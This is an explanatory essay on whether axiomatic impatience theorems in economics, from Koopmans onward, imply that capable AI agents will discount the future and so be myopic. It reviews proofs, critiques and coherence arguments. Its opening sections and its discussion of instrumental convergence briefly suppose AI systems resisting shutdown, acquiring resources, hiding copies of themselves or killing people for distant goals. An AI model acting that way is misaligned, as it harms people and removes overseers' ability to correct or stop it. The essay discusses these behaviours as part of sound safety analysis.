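# Do axiomatic impatience theorems predict that advanced AI agents will be myopic?

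## What is the argument from impatience theorems to myopic AI?

An impatience theorem is a result in mathematical economics about preferences over endless sequences of outcomes. It shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few simple conditions, called axioms, must care less about some outcomes merely because they come later. The economist Tjalling Koopmans published the first such result in 1960, and others have since proved many variants. These economists had consumers, savings and national investment in mind, but their proofs don't assume that the preferences belong to a person. The theorems therefore also apply to an artificial agent (software that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) if it has preferences over such sequences that satisfy the axioms.

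That possibility matters for AI safety because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns long-range plans. A system might gather money, computing power or influence now because they will be useful later, or resist shutdown because it can achieve nothing once it is off. A system that cared only about the next few minutes would have little reason to make such plans. If every sufficiently rational agent were provably short-sighted, some of the danger would go away without anyone having to design AI to be short-sighted.

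### Streams, discount factors and horizons

A *stream* is a sequence of outcomes, one for each time step, possibly without end. In the simplest model each outcome carries a number, its reward, and the agent values the whole stream r₀, r₁, r₂, … at

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

In exponential discounting, each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ, the *discount factor*, which is a number between 0 and 1. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* traces the model to Frank Ramsey and Paul Samuelson in the early twentieth century, and notes that Samuelson proposed a constant rate for simplicity. Koopmans's axioms later gave the constant rate a foundation.

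An agent in an uncertain world follows a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation. It can't pick a stream directly, because one policy can lead to many different streams depending on luck. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards, the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). This is the average of V over the streams the policy may produce, weighted by probability.

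The discount factor γ determines how far ahead such an agent looks. Its *effective horizon* is 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. This number is also the value of receiving a reward of 1 at every step forever, and a little under two thirds of the total weight falls within that many steps. Suppose the agent can give up one unit of reward now to get three units 50 steps later. It refuses if γ is 0.9, because the later reward is worth about 0.015 now, but accepts if γ is 0.99, because the later reward is worth about 1.8.

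People do not seem to discount exponentially. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) criticise research on inferring preferences from behaviour for considering only exponential discounters, despite extensive behavioural evidence that other models fit humans better. The best-known alternative is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the weight at delay t is 1/(1+kt), where k is a constant, so the rate of discounting falls as the delay grows. Preferences can then reverse as time passes. With k equal to 1, an agent prefers 10 units now to 15 units one step later, because the 15 are worth only 7.5 now. Ten steps in advance, the same agent prefers to wait for the 15. An exponential discounter's preference never reverses like this, because the weight on the later reward is always γ times the weight on the earlier one.

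An agent can also rank policies without discounting. The *average reward* standard ranks them by their long-run reward per step. A stream that gives nothing for a million steps and 1 per step ever after scores the same as a stream that gives 1 per step from the start. An agent that uses this standard is therefore indifferent to any finite delay.

### Four kinds of short-sightedness

The word "myopic" covers several different things in this debate, and the argument gets some of its appeal from running them together.

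The mildest is *impatience*, which means giving a reward even slightly less weight merely because it comes later. An agent with a discount factor γ of 0.999999 is impatient in this sense, but its effective horizon is a million steps. That is eleven and a half days if a step lasts one second, and more than 2,700 years if a step lasts a day. Working out how far ahead an agent looks in calendar time therefore requires the length of a step as well as the discount factor.

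*Myopia*, as used from here on, is much stronger than impatience. A myopic agent has an effective horizon so short that it does not find long-range plans worth pursuing. In the extreme case, γ = 0 and only the present step counts.

Developers can also make training short-sighted by rewarding a system only for the present step, or only for results within the present episode, a single self-contained run of a task. The goals the system learns may or may not share the limits of this training signal. Short-sighted motives also don't always produce the behaviour one would expect. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives an example with two myopic players, Alice and Bob, in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. The example then adds a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions before assigning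 payoffs. When only one player defects, each player's expected payoff is now the average of 2 and −1, which is 0.5. This makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, so two agents with no concern for the future cooperate, as agents protecting a long relationship might.

The last kind is an inability to plan far ahead. A weak chess program whose only goal is to win may still take a pawn and lose the game ten moves later, because its search did not reach that far. *Myopia and Discounting* shows how closely this can resemble a time preference. Imagine an agent that gives equal weight to all times but can only estimate the value of future events by running noisy mental simulations of them. A sensible agent adjusts each estimate toward what it expected beforehand, and adjusts noisier estimates more. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, the simulation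 gets a weight of 1/(1+αt) in the adjusted estimate, where α is the noise variance per step divided by the variance of the agent's prior beliefs. This is the same hyperbolic formula, even though the agent has no time preference. But this sort of short-sightedness should shrink as foresight improves, so it offers no reason to expect myopia in the most capable systems.

Economists use the word in yet another way. Donald Brown and Lucinda Lewis (1981) call preferences "myopic" if they have a continuity property that prevents gains far enough in the future from overturning a present preference.

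### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Capable agents are pushed toward coherent preferences.
2. Coherence includes the axioms of the impatience theorems.
3. Those axioms force the discount factor γ below 1.
4. An agent with γ below 1 is myopic.

Therefore capable agents will tend to be myopic.

The usual support for premise 1 is a *coherence argument*. Consider an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader can offer it one swap after another, charge a small fee each time, and return it to the item it started with, now poorer. An agent that keeps losing resources like this will do badly, so its designers, its competitors or the agent itself have a reason to remove the flaw. Under premise 2, an agent whose preferences over time violate one of Koopmans's axioms, or an axiom from a later theorem of the same family, has the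 same sort of flaw. This is a substantial claim, because those axioms require much more than the absence of cycles. One of them, for instance, requires that putting the same first outcome in front of two streams never changes which of the two the agent prefers.

Premise 3 states a mathematical result, and premise 4 turns it into a prediction about behaviour. That step conflates impatience, which premise 3 establishes, with the short effective horizon that the conclusion requires. An agent with γ = 0.999999 is impatient, but its effective horizon is long unless its steps are very brief.

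The conclusion would matter chiefly because of *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that very different final goals make the same means useful. Whether a system wants to prove theorems, run a factory or please its users, it will usually do better if it continues to exist and has plenty of resources. But a system that works to acquire computing power, or to hide a copy of itself, makes the effort now and benefits later. If it discounts the later benefit steeply enough, the effort is no longer worthwhile. A myopic agent would still have some reason to avoid being shut down in the next second, since it would lose the reward it expected in the seconds after that. But it would have no reason to behave well for years in order to gain power later.

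### Who has held parts of it

No author seems to have stated all four premises as one argument. The closest is *Rationalists don't care about the future*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. In it, PhilGoetz (2011) argued that standard assumptions about utility and discounting leave a rational agent with almost no reason to care about the distant future.

The post works this out for a best case for patience, in which a civilisation spreads from the centre of the galaxy at the speed of light and makes perfect use of every star it reaches. If the galaxy is a flat disc, the number of stars in use after t years is roughly 120t², and utility grows in proportion. The weight given to future utility halves every ten years, a rate that PhilGoetz took from returns on investment. Exponential decay eventually outpaces quadratic growth, so the total discounted utility is finite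 and the remote future adds almost nothing to it.

The principle is right, but the headline figure is wrong. *Rationalists don’t care about the future* says that everything after the first ten years accounts for 3.3% of the total value. A commenter, Dreaded_Anomaly, worked through the same integral and found that about 97% of the value comes after the first ten years. The share that accrues by year t is 1 − e^(−at)(1 + at + (at)²/2), with a equal to 0.0693, which gives 3.3% at ten years, half at about 39 years and 97% at a century. On its own assumptions, the post describes an agent that cares a good deal about the next hundred years, which is long enough for nearly any plan that worries AI safety researchers. The horizon depends entirely on the discount rate and on whether the agent discounts by calendar time or subjective time. For minds that run a hundred times faster and discount by subjective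 time, which the post also considers, 97% of the value arrives within a single year.

In the discussion below the post, PhilGoetz defended exponential discounting as the only self-consistent kind. Another commenter, Morendil, admitted to a sketchy understanding of the reason but described it as a matter of coherence, since any other discount function leaves an agent open to a money pump, a series of trades that drains its resources. That is close to premises 1 and 2. But consistency over time determines only the shape of the discount function, not the rate. An agent with γ equal to 1, which weights all times equally, never reverses its preferences either. PhilGoetz listed equal weighting as an option but expected it to end badly, probably with an AI that kills many people for the sake of the far future. An AI that neglected the future would have no motive to kill most of humanity as a threat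 during a dangerous transition. This is roughly the argument's safety conclusion, but the main warning in the post is that such an AI might let all life die out through neglect.

Several readers rejected the starting point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure of AI safety research, replied that rational agents "get to care about whatever the hell they want." Steve_Rayhawk objected in more detail that interest rates are poor evidence of anyone's γ. Investors discount future money because money in hand can earn a return, and that behaviour looks the same whether or not they also care less about the future for its own sake. He added that the proof of inconsistency covers only agents that always measure delays from the present. An agent could instead give each calendar date a fixed weight, in any pattern, and its plans would stay consistent over time.

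PhilGoetz's version takes γ from investment returns, so it doesn't explain why γ must be below 1. A commenter in another LessWrong exchange from about the same period offered a reason. Without discounting, an endless future can have infinite value, and an agent cannot choose between two infinite totals by looking for a finite difference. The commenter concluded that discounting is unavoidable even in an agent's ideal utility function, the one it would maximise with unlimited computing power, and above all for agents that might live forever. The commenter's example was a man who plans to play the board game go in a coffee shop for all eternity. He can pay a fee and give up a week of play to take lessons, which would turn 1% of his losses into wins. He gives up something finite for an infinite benefit, so he should take the lessons. The same reasoning applies every week after that, so he never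 plays.

An opponent in the exchange suggested adding up utility over a fixed number of years and then letting that number grow. The go player still has no best policy under this approach, because the longer the period, the more lessons he should take first. He does have one under the average reward standard. If he takes lessons in weeks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the average utility he gives up per week for lessons and the share of games he loses both fall toward zero, and no policy has a higher long-run average. An immortal agent can therefore have a best policy in this case without discounting. The puzzle shows that simple addition fails for endless futures, which is a weaker result than the commenter wanted. A proof that discounting is unavoidable would have to start from axioms.

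Time neutralists would resist the argument because they think it is a mistake to care less about an outcome merely because it comes later. Greene, a time neutralist, defends zero discounting as the standard of rationality in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, replying to Craig Callender's case that non-exponential discounting is rationally permissible. If time neutralists are right, and if growing capability does push agents toward rationality, then the pressure in premise 1 moves γ up toward 1, and the most capable agents would be the most patient.

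## What do the impatience theorems prove?

Before 1960 economists mostly treated impatience as a fact about human psychology. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk had described a general preference for earlier satisfactions, which later writers assumed. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) instead derived impatience from a few conditions on how an agent values endless streams, none of which was a preference for earlier rewards. He showed that the conditions imply impatience "at least for certain broad classes of programs" (he called streams "programs"). The result surprised him, according to Becker and Boyd's survey of this literature, *Recursive Utility* (2002).

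HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* explains that Koopmans modelled his work on the theory of choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They had found axioms for preferences over lotteries under which an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility. Koopmans looked for similar axioms for preferences over streams, under which the agent must act as if it maximised a discounted sum.

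### Koopmans's five postulates

Let x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) be a stream, and let U(x) be a number that is higher the more the agent likes x. Let (a, x) be the stream that starts with the outcome a and continues with x, so everything in x comes one step later. Koopmans imposed five conditions on U.

1. Continuity: small changes to a stream change its utility only slightly. For any two numbers M and N with M < U(x) < N, there is a distance d such that every stream within d of x has a utility between M and N. The distance between two streams is the largest gap between them in any single period.
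2. Sensitivity: the first period can make a difference. There are outcomes a and b and a stream x for which U(a, x) ≠ U(b, x).
3. Non-complementarity: the ranking of first outcomes does not depend on what follows them, and the ranking of continuations does not depend on what came first. If U(a, x) ≥ U(b, x), then U(a, y) ≥ U(b, y) for every y. If U(a, x) ≥ U(a, y), then U(b, x) ≥ U(b, y) for every b.
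4. Stationarity: U(a, x) ≥ U(a, y) if and only if U(x) ≥ U(y).
5. Boundedness: there is a best stream and a worst stream, and the utility of every other stream lies between theirs.

All five also rest on the important assumption that U exists. This means that the agent can compare any two endless streams, its comparisons never form a cycle, and a single real number represents how good each stream is.

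Stationarity is the postulate that economists argue about most. It requires that an agent that prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow also prefer one apple in 30 days to two apples in 31 days, if the intervening days are the same either way. Hyperbolic discounters violate this. Stationarity constrains the preferences an agent holds at one moment, not whether those preferences change later, so an agent with fixed weights for calendar dates, as in Steve_Rayhawk's objection, could violate it without ever abandoning a plan.

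Non-complementarity is less plausible than it looks, because whether a left shoe today is better than a hat today may well depend on whether a right shoe is coming tomorrow. In *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, Lauwers (2014) calls independence between periods unrealistic and, citing Koopmans, treats it as a way to make the investigation easier.

### Impatience without a discount factor

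Non-complementarity and stationarity together give the utility of a stream a recursive structure:

U(a, x) = W(u(a), U(x))

Here u(a) is the immediate utility of the first outcome, and W combines it with U(x), the utility of everything after. The single number u(a) is enough to represent a because the ranking of first outcomes is the same whatever follows. Two continuations also keep their ranking when the same outcome is put in front of both, so U(x) is enough to represent x.

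Koopmans then defined impatience as a property of particular streams. Take a stream that starts with a and then b, where u(a) > u(b), and continues with x. The agent is impatient at that stream if swapping the first two outcomes makes it worse:

W(u(a), W(u(b), U(x))) > W(u(b), W(u(a), U(x)))

He proved that this inequality holds throughout certain "zones" in the space of triples (u(a), u(b), U(x)), which is why the abstract of the 1960 paper refers to broad classes of streams rather than all streams.

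At this stage the agent need not have a constant discount factor. Becker and Boyd discuss a utility function from the economists Epstein and Hynes, in which W(u(a), U(x)) = (U(x) − 1)e^(−u(a)). The future is multiplied by e^(−u(a)), which depends on the utility of the present outcome. When that utility is 0.01 the factor is about 0.99, and when it is 1 the factor is about 0.37. The agent therefore satisfies the recursion but becomes more impatient as its present outcome improves.

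*Stationary Utility and Time Perspective* (Diamond, Koopmans and Williamson 1962, published in a journal in 1964) added a result about delay. Suppose an agent prefers stream x to stream y, and both are then delayed by putting the same outcome a first. The utility gap between them changes from U(x) − U(y) to U(a, x) − U(a, y). Preferences have weak time perspective if the gap never grows, and strong time perspective if it always shrinks. The size of the gap depends on the utility scale, which the agent's ranking of streams does not determine. According to Becker and Boyd, the paper proved that for any preferences that meet the postulates, there is some scale with weak time perspective.

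Weak time perspective alone is compatible with perfect patience, because a utility gap that stays the same size also counts as never growing. HET Website offers an intuition for a stronger condition. Two streams that share their first period are less different than they would be without it, so their utilities should be closer together. But for an agent that simply adds up rewards, the delay leaves the gap unchanged, and the intuition doesn't show that this agent is mistaken.

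### Why the discount factor must lie below one

To get the discounted sum, Koopmans needed one more axiom, which Becker and Boyd call *extended independence*. It requires that the agent's ranking of outcomes in the first two periods not depend on what happens afterward. If (a, b, x) is at least as good as (c, d, x), then (a, b, y) is at least as good as (c, d, y) for every continuation y.

Given this axiom, the agent can evaluate the first two periods together, independently of the other periods. Stationarity extends this independence to the second and third periods, the third and fourth, and so on. A standard theorem about independent factors then lets us write the utility of a stream as a sum, V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + …, with a separate function for each period.

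Stationarity also ties these functions together. If two streams start with the same outcome, dropping it and moving everything else up a step must leave their ranking as it was. So the functions V₂, V₃, V₄, … must rank streams exactly as V₁, V₂, V₃, … do. Additive scales that produce the same ranking can differ only in their unit and zero point, so each function must be the previous one multiplied by the same positive number. Call that number γ and write u for V₁. The recursion becomes

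U(a, x) = u(a) + γU(x)

So far γ could be any positive number. If it were zero, nothing after the first step would count, and the agent would be indifferent between (a, x) and (a, y) even when it preferred x to y, which would violate stationarity. The theorem therefore rules out complete myopia.

Now suppose that γ = 1, and let K be the utility of the constant stream a, a, a, …. Adding another a to the front leaves the stream unchanged, so the recursion gives K = u(a) + K, and hence u(a) = 0. This holds for every outcome a, so the first outcome never affects a stream's utility, which contradicts sensitivity.

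Suppose instead that γ is greater than 1. Take two streams x and y with U(x) − U(y) = D, where D is positive, and put the outcome a in front of both n times. Each repetition multiplies the gap by γ, so it becomes γⁿD. With γ = 1.01, a thousand repetitions make the gap about 21,000 times as large, and with enough repetitions the gap exceeds any bound. But if there is a best stream and a worst stream, no gap can exceed the difference in U between them, so γ must be less than 1.

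The argument against γ = 1 depends on subtracting K from both sides, which is legitimate only if K is finite. An agent that adds up rewards without discounting gives an endless stream of good outcomes an infinite total, so the subtraction fails and no contradiction follows. The postulates exclude this case by requiring a real number for every stream, which lets the proof rule out γ = 1. The immortal go player from the earlier LessWrong exchange ran into the same difficulty with infinite totals.

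### Repairing the theorem

*Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) shows that Koopmans's conditions have a consequence he did not foresee. They force the utility of single outcomes to have an upper limit, even if one drops the postulate that there is a best and a worst stream.

Their example uses amounts of money. If u rises without limit, some streams of fast-growing payments have an infinite discounted sum, and each of these must be better than every stream with a finite sum. The values of U then split into a lower part for finite sums and an upper part for infinite ones. Raising the first payment slightly gives a better stream whose sum is still finite, so the lower part has no highest point. Lowering a payment slightly gives a worse stream whose sum is still infinite, so the upper part has no lowest point. But Koopmans also assumed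 that U takes every value in some interval, and when an interval is split in two, either the lower part has a highest point or the upper part has a lowest point. So no stream can have an infinite sum, and u must have an upper limit.

Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid this by not requiring the agent to rank every conceivable stream. The set of streams must include all those that eventually settle on one outcome and stay there, but beyond that it is flexible. They keep sensitivity, stationarity and the independence of the first two periods. They require continuity only among streams that are constant after a given period, where just finitely many outcomes can vary. In place of Koopmans's stronger continuity they add two conditions:

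- *Constant-equivalence*: for every stream in the set, there is a constant stream that the agent finds exactly as good.
- *Tail robustness*: if x is better than getting β forever, then x is still better when β replaces everything after period T, for all T that are late enough. The same holds with "worse" in place of "better".

An agent meets all these conditions exactly when it ranks streams by a discounted sum with some continuous, non-constant u and some γ strictly between 0 and 1. Its preferences determine γ uniquely.

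Tail robustness excludes values of γ above 1. The paper uses an example to show why such values must be excluded. Suppose an agent's γ is 2, and it assigns cake a utility of 1 and bread a utility of 0. A day of cake followed by bread forever is then worth 1, and ten days of cake followed by bread forever are worth 1,023. But the recursion requires the value K of cake forever to satisfy K = 1 + 2K, so K is −1. The agent therefore prefers cake to bread for any finite number of days, but prefers bread forever to cake forever.

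For bounded streams, Bleichrodt and colleagues show that monotonicity can replace tail robustness. This matters because tail robustness might seem to assume the conclusion, since it amounts to assuming that a sufficiently remote future can't overturn a preference. Monotonicity is a much milder requirement. It says that a stream at least as good as another in every period is at least as good overall, and strictly better overall if it is also strictly better in some period. The cake-hater violates monotonicity too.

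Continuity deserves more suspicion. For infinite streams, what it requires depends on how we measure the distance between them, and Becker and Boyd credit Koopmans with first noticing that the choice of measure can hide an assumption about behaviour. If we change a stream of zeros so that the outcome in period one million is 1, the new stream is one unit from the original on Koopmans's measure, which is the largest gap in any period. On another common measure, which gives each period half the weight of the one before, the two streams are almost identical. An agent whose preferences are continuous on that second measure must neglect remote events, because the measure already discounts them. Koopmans's result is more interesting because he didn't build discounting into his measure. Lauwers mentions the opposite extreme, where any two different streams count as far apart, so every ranking is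 continuous and the axiom has no content. Because continuity depends so much on the choice of measure, it is hard to see it as a plain requirement of rationality.

### What a patient agent gives up

The theorems show that a patient agent must violate at least one axiom, and that different patient agents violate different ones. They do not show that patience is self-contradictory.

An agent that ranks streams by their long-run average reward violates sensitivity, because no single period, including the first, can change that average. Some streams also have no long-run average. For example, if runs of zeros and ones alternate and each run is twice as long as the one before, the running average swings between about one third and two thirds forever. Becker and Boyd describe the Banach limit, which assigns such streams a value within the range of the swings but also violates sensitivity.

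An agent that judges a stream by its worst period is also patient, since it doesn't matter when the worst period comes. Becker and Boyd count this maximin rule among the recursive ones, but it fails the strict form of stationarity given above. The agent prefers a constant stream of 2s to a constant stream of 1s, but becomes indifferent between them if an outcome of 0 is added to the front of each.

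The *overtaking criterion* stays closer to simple addition. It ranks stream x above stream y if, from some point on, x always has the higher running total. It gives all periods equal weight and ranks a stream higher after any improvement, even in a single period. But it can't rank some pairs of streams, such as 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …. The first is ahead by 1 after every odd number of periods and behind by 1 after every even number. Discounting with any γ below 1 ranks the first stream higher, by (1−γ)/(1+γ), which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1.

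Overtaking also violates continuity, even on very simple streams. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, and the other gives nothing now and a tiny reward ε in every later period. However small a positive ε is, the running total of the tiny rewards eventually passes 1 and stays ahead, so the patient agent chooses them. If ε is exactly zero, it prefers the 1. This switch at zero violates even the weak form of continuity in the 2008 theorem. The example also shows why unlimited patience is unattractive, since the agent would make any finite sacrifice for a permanent gain too small to notice. In HET Website's version, a planner starves one generation to death for minuscule benefits to all later ones.

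Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, added a further result on this conflict, which he credited to Menahem Yaari. No complete and continuous ranking of infinite utility streams can both rate a stream as better whenever any single period improves and rate it as equally good when two periods swap outcomes.

A complete patient ranking is possible without continuity, as Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980. His proof uses the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees certain objects exist without specifying them. Lauwers and, independently, William Zame later showed that no proof could specify such a ranking explicitly. Lauwers considers streams of only zeros and ones, and rankings that treat periods equally and prefer one stream to another if it is never worse and is better in infinitely many periods. Every such ranking is either incomplete or has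 no explicit description. So nobody could write down a complete ranking of this kind or program an AI system to follow it.

The remaining option is to compare fewer streams. Koopmans took it seriously because he had an ethical preference for treating generations alike and saw the theorem as an obstacle to that. In a later paper on economic growth, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he described how Frank Ramsey had avoided the problem in 1928. Ramsey considered only paths that approach "bliss" fast enough, bliss being a state in which people want no more goods or more capital would produce nothing extra. An undiscounted criterion works within that set, and every path outside it is clearly inferior to those inside. Koopmans adapted the method to a growing population. An agent that faces only a limited range of streams may therefore be able to rank all its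 real options without discounting, though it can't extend the ranking to every imaginable stream and still satisfy the other postulates.

How much this matters for an AI agent depends on whether violating the axioms would make it worse off, which the theorems do not address. They also cover only streams of outcomes that are certain, while a real agent chooses among policies with uncertain results.

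### The theorems set no rate

The theorems show that an agent satisfying the full set of axioms has some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. As Lauwers states explicitly, the axioms do not determine its value. Bleichrodt and colleagues' theorem is an equivalence, so it also implies that for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, whether 0.5 or 0.999999999, and a suitable u, the discounted sum satisfies every axiom on streams for which it is finite. Obeying these axioms more carefully would therefore not move an agent from one value to the other.

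Under a discounted sum, getting the better outcome a first and the worse outcome b second, rather than the reverse, raises the value of a stream by (1−γ)(u(a) − u(b)). This gain is half the difference in utility between the outcomes when γ is 0.5 and a billionth of it when γ is 0.999999999. The agent is impatient in the theorem's sense even in the second case.

Much smaller differences in γ also matter over long periods. Lauwers reproduces figures for how much a one-dollar investment must return to be worth making under two annual discount factors of the sort that economists use, 0.9862 and 0.9737. Both factors satisfy the axioms. If the return comes in 50 years, it must be $2.00 under the first factor and $3.79 under the second. The amounts rise to about $16 and $206 for a return in 200 years, and to about $1.1 million and $372 billion for a return in 1,000 years.

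One qualification is that if the set of streams includes some whose rewards grow without end, γ must be low enough to keep their discounted sums finite. Bleichrodt and colleagues work out a case in which outcomes can grow by a constant factor each step and multiplying all outcomes by the same number never changes a preference. If utility along the fastest-growing stream rises by 3% a step, γ must be below 1/1.03, or about 0.971. That value alone suggests an effective horizon of at most about 34 steps. But the agent's plans also depend on how fast rewards grow. On that stream, each step's discounted utility is 1.03γ times the previous step's. This factor must be less than 1 but can be arbitrarily close to it, so even here the axioms put no limit on how far ahead the agent may look.

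An example from Lauwers shows what all discounters have in common and how much they can still differ. A society that lives off a forest can cut at a sustainable rate, which gives every generation a utility of 0.25. Or it can cut very little for n generations, at a utility of 0.1 each, and then cut at the full rate for another n, at a utility of 1 each. The forest is then gone, and every later generation gets 0. If the discount weights are scaled to add up to 1, the sustainable path is worth 0.25 and the destructive path is worth 0.1 + 0.9z − z², where z = γⁿ and γ is the discount factor. The destructive path's value peaks at about 0.3025, when z is near 0.45.

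A discounter with γ close to 1 can always find an n that makes z roughly 0.45, so it ends up destroying the forest however patient it is. Greater patience only makes the plan longer. The best plan is to hold back for about 80 generations before cutting at the full rate if γ is 0.99, and for about 800,000 generations if γ is 0.999999.

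## Does pressure toward coherence make agents discount?

The impatience theorems do not apply to an agent that violates any one of their axioms. Predicting that capable AI agents will discount therefore requires a reason to think they will come to satisfy the axioms. The usual reason is that an agent that violates them loses something it values.

### The coherence argument and its critics

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro illustrated cyclic preferences with a traveller who keeps paying for taxi rides in a circle, an example that Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats. The traveller is following a *dominated strategy*, which means that another available strategy would leave them better off in some way they care about and no worse off in any other. According to the argument, advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies, so they will behave as if they maximised expected utility. *Math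 for AI safety* (2026) gives a recent version, in which competition may select for such agents even if nobody designed them that way.

The target of the argument comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. An agent acts as if it maximised expected utility exactly when its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, it prefers one of them or is indifferent.
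- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will swap B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, but not when that chance is large enough.

None of these concerns time, and the continuity axiom here is a different condition from Koopmans's, despite the shared name.

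The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that agents will follow dominated strategies unless they maximise expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy their axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but they did not prove that an agent that violates the axioms will follow dominated strategies. "Dutch book" theorems show that some agents will accept bets that are sure to lose, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, concerns dominated strategies but assumes complete and transitive preferences.

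One reader answered with a theorem about an agent that puts a price on every switch between situations. If the agent never pays to end up back where it started, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that having no cycles is much weaker than maximizing expected utility. Another reader objected that, by Thornley's reasoning, there are no voting impossibility theorems either, since their assumptions can also fail in practice. Neither reply justifies assuming completeness, which is the gap Thornley identified. Koopmans also needed completeness, because he assumed that every stream has a utility.

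Completeness is a stronger condition than it looks. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, its preferences are incomplete. Such an agent may trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, since neither trade goes against its preferences. It would then have the egg it started with and one dollar less.

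Thornley's remedy is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent would refuse the egg alone. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends completeness as a requirement of rationality, sees no reason why the egg and the dollar should affect the second trade, when they are no longer on offer. But an artificial agent could follow the policy whether or not rationality permits it. It would only need to remember its past options, and the policy never makes it act against a preference.

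*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and a co-author, offers a reply that depends less on the definition of rationality. Two people share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how to rank anchovy. One vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and the other vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. If each gives up a veto with a suitable probability, they will have anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. The pair, or a single agent with the same gaps in its preferences, therefore has an incentive to fill those gaps in advance.

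This result relies on the odd assumption that the two people ignore the future whenever they consider a trade, but think ahead when they agree to give up their vetoes. If they never thought ahead, they would have no reason to make the agreement. Wentworth and his co-author acknowledge this assumption.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports Thornley's position with a formal rule for choosing among whole plans. It distinguishes agents whose preferences never force them to accept a sure loss from agents that never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, and seeks conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences can meet the second, stronger standard. AI systems may also acquire complete preferences for reasons unrelated to avoiding losses. People who supply preference data for training must usually pick one of two answers, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete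 Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises this practice because it hides cases in which the answers are not comparable.

### How strong is the pressure?

Even if no theorem forces agents to be coherent, incoherence might tend to disappear. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways this could happen. An agent may reform its own preferences, the people or processes that build it may change them, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

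Grace was answering Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who had observed that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches on the floor is coherent if it wants those twitches. Grace replied that coherence depends on what an agent wants as well as what it does. Imagine an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to evenings only. The user now pays $6 for less access than the original $5 membership gave. If the assistant wanted to save money and get a good membership, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could invent a goal that fits all three decisions.

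The strength of the pressure toward coherence is unknown. Grace notes that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent would correct itself only if it detected the flaw, faced a realistic chance of a loss large enough to matter, saw the loss as a reason to change, and could alter its own preferences.

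Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, doubts that advanced AI will become fully immune to exploitation, noting that some successful institutions are not. Company boards, for example, decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic collective preferences even if every director's preferences are transitive. An agent loses nothing from a flaw that nobody exploits, and a determined adversary can still use lies or threats against a perfectly coherent agent. Maximising expected utility exactly over detailed descriptions of the world is also computationally infeasible, and the effort spent on removing inconsistencies could instead improve the agent in other ways.

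Bales ends with the weaker prediction that AI will move toward immunity to exploitation, especially in situations it often meets and where the risk is serious. This is plausible and helps the argument for myopia, but it can support only those impatience axioms whose violation leads to realistic losses.

### Which impatience axioms guard against loss?

Suppose an agent has a fixed ranking of all the histories its life might follow, past and future included, with no cycles or gaps. It accepts a trade only if it ranks the resulting history, after any fee, above its current one. No finite series of trades can therefore leave it with a history it ranks below the one it started with, so a trader can exploit it only through an endless series of offers. This is true whatever the ranking looks like, so it holds for patient and impatient agents alike.

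The coherence argument therefore gives no support to most of Koopmans's postulates, such as non-complementarity. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* describes someone who prefers a three-day menu of fish, vegetables, fish to one of vegetables, fish, vegetables, but who doesn't want fish twice in a row. If fish is certain today, this person prefers the second menu for the following three days. That violates both non-complementarity and stationarity, but a trader can't profit from it as long as the person remembers today's dinner. Someone who forgot it would want the first menu again tomorrow and might pay to switch.

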